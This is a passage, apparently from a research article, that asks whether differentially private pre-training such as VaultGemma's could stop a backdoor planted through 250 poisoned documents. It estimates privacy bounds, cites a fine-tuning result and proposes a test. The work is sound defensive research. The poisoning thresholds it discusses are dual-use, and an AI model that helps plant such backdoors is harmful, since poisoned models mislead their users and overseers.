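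The documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill at least 411 of VaultGemma's sequences and raise the exponent to at least 822.

Chaining the guarantee like this gives a looser bound than necessary, as the certificates for DP-SGD showed, but a tighter calculation still leaves too weak a guarantee. If VaultGemma's training mixture contained about 13 trillion tokens, the size of the dataset it came from, each sequence took part in about four steps. By a rough estimate along the lines of Saxena and colleagues' analysis, the guarantee would then allow 250 poisoned sequences to shift the outcome by about ten standard deviations, enough to make a one-in-a-billion outcome almost certain.

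No published study appears to have attacked a language model during private pre-training, so experiments still need to test whether it can resist 250 poisoned documents. The closest evidence comes from Waheed and colleagues' fine-tuning test, in which DP-SGD stopped 67 poisoned records but not 673. Clipping might weaken a pre-training attack considerably, but it would also weaken what the model learns from 250 legitimate documents about an obscure subject. An informative experiment would plant a backdoor and a harmless invented fact, each in 250 documents, and check whether a privately trained model learns the fact but not the backdoor.
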